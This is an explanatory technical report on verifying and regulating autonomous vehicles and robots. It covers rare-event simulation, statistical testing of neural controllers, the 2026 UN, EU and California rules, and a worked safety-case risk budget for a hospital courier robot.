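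Suppose a car fails only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard on ice. This happens in 1 scenario in 100,000, and the car then crashes 10% of the time, so the true risk is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs on average to produce one crash. If the engineers put ice and hard braking into every run, 1,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 1 in 100,000, so the estimate is

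$$\frac{100}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10^{-6},$$

with a typical error of about 10%.

This reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of a thousand or more, but the engineers must know how often hard braking on ice occurs, which the simulator can't provide. An error of a factor of ten in that figure changes the answer by the same factor. They must also have included every condition in which the car can fail, and the simulator can't provide that list either. If the car also crashes when low sun blinds its camera on a dry road, the icy runs won't include those crashes, and the estimate will look just as precise. Engineers can protect against this by including some runs of ordinary driving, although the rule of three still applies to those runs.

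Other search programs change a scenario step by step to bring the car closer to a crash. They are very useful for finding faults, but they don't sample scenarios with known probabilities, so a search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper limit on the risk, however long it runs.

### Testing learned controllers statistically

Statistical model checking applies the same reasoning to a controller in a simulator. Engineers draw scenarios at random, run each for a fixed time and check whether the machine breaks a requirement. To show with 99% confidence that it breaks one in at most 1% of scenarios, they need 459 runs without a violation, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n \le 0.01$. This number doesn't depend on the size of the neural network or the number of state variables, whereas network verifiers become less practical as either grows.

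Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this test into training. They start with a small region of states in which a simple controller is provably safe on a linear model of the machine. Then they repeat four steps:

1. Train a neural controller on a set of scenarios that start in the region.
2. Test it on new random scenarios from the same region.
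3. If any run fails, add it to the training set, train again and restart the test.
4. If the test succeeds, enlarge the region in one direction and continue.

The method was tested on a cart that balances a pole and on a four-rotor drone. The final controllers had no violations in the test, and their regions were 6.14 times as large as the provably safe ones for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the drone. If these figures are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, both regions are about 57% wider in each direction on average, because the cart has 4 state variables and the drone has 12. Four controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning, three of them with added safety measures, failed between 2.55% and 54.05% of the time.

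The 1% limit applies to starting states spread evenly over the region. The region is a 12-dimensional ellipsoid, and the inner part that is half as wide contains only 1/4,096 of the volume. Hardly any test runs would start there, although many pass through it on their way to a steady hover. A drone that usually starts close to hovering could therefore fail more often or less often than the test suggests.

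Repeating the test also makes it more likely that an unsafe controller will pass by luck. An unsafe controller has up to a 1% chance of passing each test, so over 50 tests of unsafe controllers, the chance of at least one pass could reach 39%. An engineer who copies the method should therefore run a final test on new scenarios after all training has ended. At this level of risk, the final test takes only another 459 runs. Showing a failure probability of at most one in a million with the same confidence would take 4.6 million runs.

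Curcio and colleagues then tried the controllers on real machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The drone's provably safe controller failed in the wind, which its proof had not allowed for, while the neural controllers completed the course. In a separate comparison on the real cart, an early neural controller that had passed the test only for the small region failed to keep the pole balanced, but its final version succeeded. Passing in simulation at the 1% level was therefore not enough on the real cart, and the size of the region in which a controller passed better predicted its performance.

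## Putting the evidence before a regulator

None of the main rules for self-driving cars, aircraft or industrial robots requires a maker to prove that its machine is safe with probability one. The newest rules for cars require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A probability-one proof can support one claim in that argument, but the maker still has to show that the risks the proof doesn't cover are small enough.

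### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to write into their own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

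The binding regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

The draft global regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) requires an automated car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The car's maker must submit a safety case, open its safety management to auditors, show that its simulators and other tests are credible, and monitor the cars in service. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the regulation relies more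 on these duties than on pass/fail tests.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means automated driving system. Taken alone, this rule allows no collisions caused by the car, though like RSS it doesn't cover other collisions. The draft also requires the car to reduce the severity of collisions it can't avoid, and it sets no numerical performance requirements. The maker has to persuade an assessor that the remaining risk is reasonable, which is much less demanding than proving that the car will never cause a collision. The older UN rules for lane-keeping systems, in the copy on Lexploria, rule out only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

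The standard of a competent and careful driver also has no numerical definition. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have makers explain how they apply the standard and assessors presume no single method better than the others, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have authorities check that a maker's safety policy recognises the inherent risks of automated driving. A company that claimed zero risk for the whole car would struggle to pass that check.

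A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the UN rules a beginning, not the definitive validation of the technology.

### Absolute duties under stated conditions

The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, and parts of them look much more like a theorem. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a car travelling at up to 60 km/h in town must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

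The duty towards vehicles that cut in depends on the time to collision, the time left if neither vehicle changes speed. The regulation assumes 0.1 s to start braking, 0.3 s to reach full braking, and then 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the car must avoid a collision if the time is at least

$$\frac{16.7}{2 \times 6} + 0.1 + \frac{0.3}{2} \approx 1.64 \text{ s},$$

provided that the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in. A probability-one proof suits such a duty well, because it too promises an outcome whenever certain conditions hold. The duty applies in all environmental conditions, however, and ordinary tyres can't deliver 6 m/s² on ice. A maker would presumably have to keep the car off ice altogether. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex changes the annex that contains these duties, so the figures need checking against the current version.

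The European Commission defines a vehicle's overall risk as "unreasonable" if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. In a footnote, it suggests a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, which makers may replace with another measure if they can justify it. A fleet of 20,000 cars at that limit, each operating 3,000 hours a year, would average six deaths a year.

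### California and the federal government

California's new rules, approved on April 28, 2026, require a safety case for a permit. The evidence must cover at least 14 areas, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can bring in outside experts to review it, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Before it allows commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

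California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the required test mileage as 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or ten times as much for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate of such crashes is below about 30 per million miles. That limit is eight times the human rate Waymo uses for comparison, so nearly all of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

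California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker to certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves in areas outside their operational design domain. This design requirement is absolute, and the article sets no probability for it. An engineer could prove that the software never engages when the vehicle's map position is outside the permitted area, but the proof would assume that the position is correct.

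The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026. In January, NHTSA requested comments on the draft UN template in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). On July 31 the agency opened a docket to update its voluntary guidance. The proposed topics include safety cases, and comments are due to close a year later. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and a safety case is hard to fit into that form.

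Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty of writing law that gives companies enough certainty without overregulating them. Fixed metrics and checklists are one way to make the law more concrete. A company would know when it had done enough, but a checklist can't include a hazard that its writers never thought of.

### Numerical targets for aircraft and robots

Aviation and robotics do use numbers. The numbers measure different events, so the smallest isn't necessarily the strictest:

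| Field | Event | Target per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | One type of catastrophic system failure | $10^{-9}$ |
| Robots, performance level d | Dangerous failure of one safety function | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| Robots, performance level e | Dangerous failure of one safety function | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| Fully automated vehicles in the EU (indicative) | A death | $10^{-7}$ |

Regulators derived the aviation figure by starting from about $10^{-7}$ catastrophic system failures per flight hour for a whole aircraft and dividing that rate among roughly 100 types of failure.

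The performance levels come from ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, specifies which level a robot's safety functions need. Its 2011 edition generally required level d with two channels, so that one fault could not disable the function. The 2025 edition sets requirements for each function separately. A dangerous failure here is one that would prevent a safety function, such as the emergency stop, from working when needed, whether or not anyone is nearby.

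All of these targets are above zero, and they apply mainly to hardware, because parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. A software fault is present from the start, so aviation's software standard, DO-178C, sets requirements for how developers write and check the code rather than a target failure probability. Its supplement DO-333 lets developers use a formal proof in place of some of the testing, as evidence that the software meets its specification.

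### A proof as one claim in a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each has evidence behind it. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), ISO 26262 covers hazards in cars caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise from performance limits or foreseeable misuse when nothing has broken. If a camera works as built but fails to recognise a child, the hazard falls under ISO 21448.

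Suppose a company wants to put the courier robot into a hospital. Its main claim is that the robot has at most $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per operating hour throughout a ten-year life. In this example, a dangerous failure means that the robot is still moving when it touches a person, or that it drives over the top stair. The company has proved that its monitor prevents both, provided that:

1. the sensors report every nearby person and the stair edge, with an error of at most 12 cm;
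2. nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s;
3. the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² on the actual floor;
4. each check finishes in time or counts as failed;
5. the installed program matches the verified one, and nothing else can command the motors;
6. the robot can safely stand wherever it stops.

The safety case can then include the claim that the planner contributes zero risk while these assumptions hold. Each assumption also becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

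Going through the list may show that an assumption is plainly false. Hospital staff run to emergencies, so the second assumption would fail every day. The company could estimate how often people run, but it is simpler to change the proof. Raising the assumed speed to 5 m/s increases the clear distance needed by a robot moving at 1 m/s from 1.55 m to 3.35 m, before any allowance for sensor error. The robot has to slow down more often, but the company no longer has to argue that nobody runs.

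A safety case for a new kind of controller rests on new assumptions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers templates for cars driven by an AI model that takes camera images and human instructions as input. The instructions create additional hazards, which the safety case has to cover.

### A budget of $10^{-7}$ an hour

The company divides its limit among the ways the assumptions can fail. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real robot:

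| Source of failure | Limit per hour | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and monitor | 0 under the assumptions | Machine-checked proof, verified code | An error in the proof |
| Misperception | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Staged encounters | Both sensors miss the same person |
| Hardware failure | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | Failure data for parts, brake tests | One cause disables both brakes |
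| Leaving the operational design domain | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | Hospital records, wet-floor trials | A condition nobody listed |

**Misperception.** Testing this limit directly would take 60 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would need 12 years. The company instead uses two sensors. Suppose a robot meets 20 people an hour, its laser scanner misses 1 in 100,000, and a camera misses 1 in 4,000 of the people the scanner has missed. The rate of joint misses is

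$$20 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{4{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}.$$

About 300,000 staged encounters without a miss would support the scanner's figure with 95% confidence. The camera's figure needs 12,000 encounters in which the scanner has failed. Those occur naturally once every 5,000 hours, so waiting for them would again take 60 million hours. The engineers can cause scanner failures on purpose, for example with black clothing or a dirty lens, but the result covers only the causes they tried, which makes the camera's figure the weakest part of the budget.

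Monitoring in service helps check the scanner's assumed miss rate. At that rate, the fleet would record about 1,000 scanner misses a year that the camera caught, so the company would know within weeks if the true rate were ten times higher. Measures that give such early warnings are called leading indicators. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested some for cars on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

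**Hardware failure.** The robot has two brakes, which it tests every eight hours. Each fails about once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail between the same two tests at a rate of about $(10^{-6})^2 \times 8 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$ per hour. But if 2% of failures disable both at once, the rate is $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 2,500 times higher and uses two-thirds of the allowance. ISO 13849 lets designers assume 2% if their design scores enough points on a checklist. The assessor should examine that checklist at least as closely as the data for the parts.

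**Leaving the domain.** Suppose the robot meets a floor too slippery for its braking model once in 1,000 hours, fails to notice 1 time in 1,000, and has someone within the extra stopping distance 1 time in 50. All three then happen together at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. The rate of slippery floors and the chance that someone is too close both depend on the building, so evidence from one hospital may not apply to another.

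If the company has 95% confidence in each of the three limits, its confidence that all three hold may be only 85%. To be 95% confident in all three together, it needs about 98.3% confidence in each. Where the evidence for a limit comes from failure-free trials, this takes 37% more of them.

The zero for the planner also carries doubt. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident in the proof and thinks that, if it is wrong, the planner could fail once in 100,000 hours. Averaged over that doubt, the planner's rate is

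$$0.01 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is the entire budget. The company can reduce this by having a second program check the proof, or by testing the planner enough to show that even a faulty one would rarely fail. An assessor may prefer to report the confidence separately from the rate, but can't leave it out.

### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Sign of a weak claim |
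|---|---|
| Which event counts as unsafe, and over what period? | No horizon, or a risk per decision without the number of decisions |
| What did the proof model? | Only a simulator, with no measurements on the machine |
| How large can disturbances be? | Gaussian noise and ordinary motors, yet "probability one" |
| Does the proof cover the installed code? | No mention of rounding, timing or the compiler |
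| What happens if the monitor gives no answer? | The unchecked action goes ahead |
| Who checks each assumption in service? | A list of assumptions with nobody responsible for them |
| How many tests were independent? | Thousands of runs of a few situations |
| Which software version produced the evidence? | Results from several versions added together |

The assessor should also ask what result would make the company withdraw its claim. For the courier robot, one answer could be a scanner miss rate above 1 in 100,000. A company that can't name any such result probably hasn't connected its evidence to its argument.

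Even a thorough assessor sees only part of the evidence. Under the EU rules, the authority verifies the maker's argument through targeted spot checks and tests, and the maker remains responsible for the vehicle's safety.

### After a software update

A company has to repeat whatever evidence the update could have changed. For the courier robot:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Planner | Tests of the whole robot, and how often the monitor intervenes |
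| Monitor | The proof, the check of the compiled code and the timing analysis |
| Perception software | The miss rates of both sensors, separately and together |
| Brakes, tyres or load | Braking tests and hardware failure rates |
| New building | Floor conditions, walking speeds and safe places to stop |

The proof still holds when the planner is replaced, but the new planner can affect the rest of the budget. If it routes the robot through busier corridors, the robot meets more people and the misperception rate rises, even though neither sensor has changed.

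Computers can repeat some of this work with little human effort. They can rerun a machine-checked proof after every change to the monitor, though people have to repair it if a step no longer holds. The company can also replay stored sensor data through new perception software overnight. Replay can't show how people would have reacted if the robot had moved differently, so some new trials are still necessary.

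Engineers also have to look for effects outside the part they changed. Waymo's school-bus recall followed a release that made an older rule elsewhere in the software dangerous, and testing only the changed part could have missed the problem.

California requires a permit amendment for any of seven listed changes, and Covington gives changes to the level of automation and the days of operation as examples. For an amendment, the DMV requires an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. The application form is for changes to "operational parameters", so it is unclear whether a release like Waymo's would need an amendment.

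The EU rules require makers to show that their update process complies with a separate UN regulation. Cars must also record which software was running at each logged event, so that investigators can separate the evidence by version. The UN is still discussing how to treat learned models. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. Japan has raised concerns about cars in which a single AI model does all the driving, because investigators can't easily trace the cause of an accident. A separate monitor would partly ease this concern, since its log shows which plans it approved and under what assumptions.

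### Whether the proof earns its cost

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who developed RSS, make the best-known case for formal models. They calculated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one death per billion hours by driving alone, and would have to repeat those miles after changing its software. A formal model removes a whole class of planning errors. It also makes responsibility explicit, because investigators can check after a crash whether the car broke its rules or an assumption failed.

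Koopman, who led the drafting of the safety-case standard UL 4600, doubts that this addresses the main danger, because the risk remains in the assumptions. He wants companies to keep measuring whether their safety claims hold on the road. Zhao and colleagues take a middle position, treating a proof as a reason for initial confidence that operating experience must then confirm.

Companies seldom publish how much work their proofs take. The best-documented case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years, while proving it correct took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and methods. Testing had found 16 defects before the proof began, and the proof exposed another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

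Much of the disagreement is about how risky the planner would be without a proof. If the courier robot's planner would otherwise cause $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures an hour, the proof reduces the robot's total risk by a factor of 11. If reviews and tests already keep that rate to $10^{-8}$, the proof reduces the total by only 9%, and the company would do more good by spending the money on sensors.

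Waymo's school-bus violations partly support both sides. A broad enough proof about the planner could have caught the faulty rule about clearing the road, but not the remote assistant's wrong answer.

For a small monitor, the proof looks worth the effort. At seL4's rate, excluding work on the reusable tools, proving 3,000 lines of code would take about four person-years. Showing by testing alone that the planner causes at most $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures an hour would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 60 years for the fleet of 1,000 robots. But the proof would not reduce the 60 million hours needed for the misperception limit.
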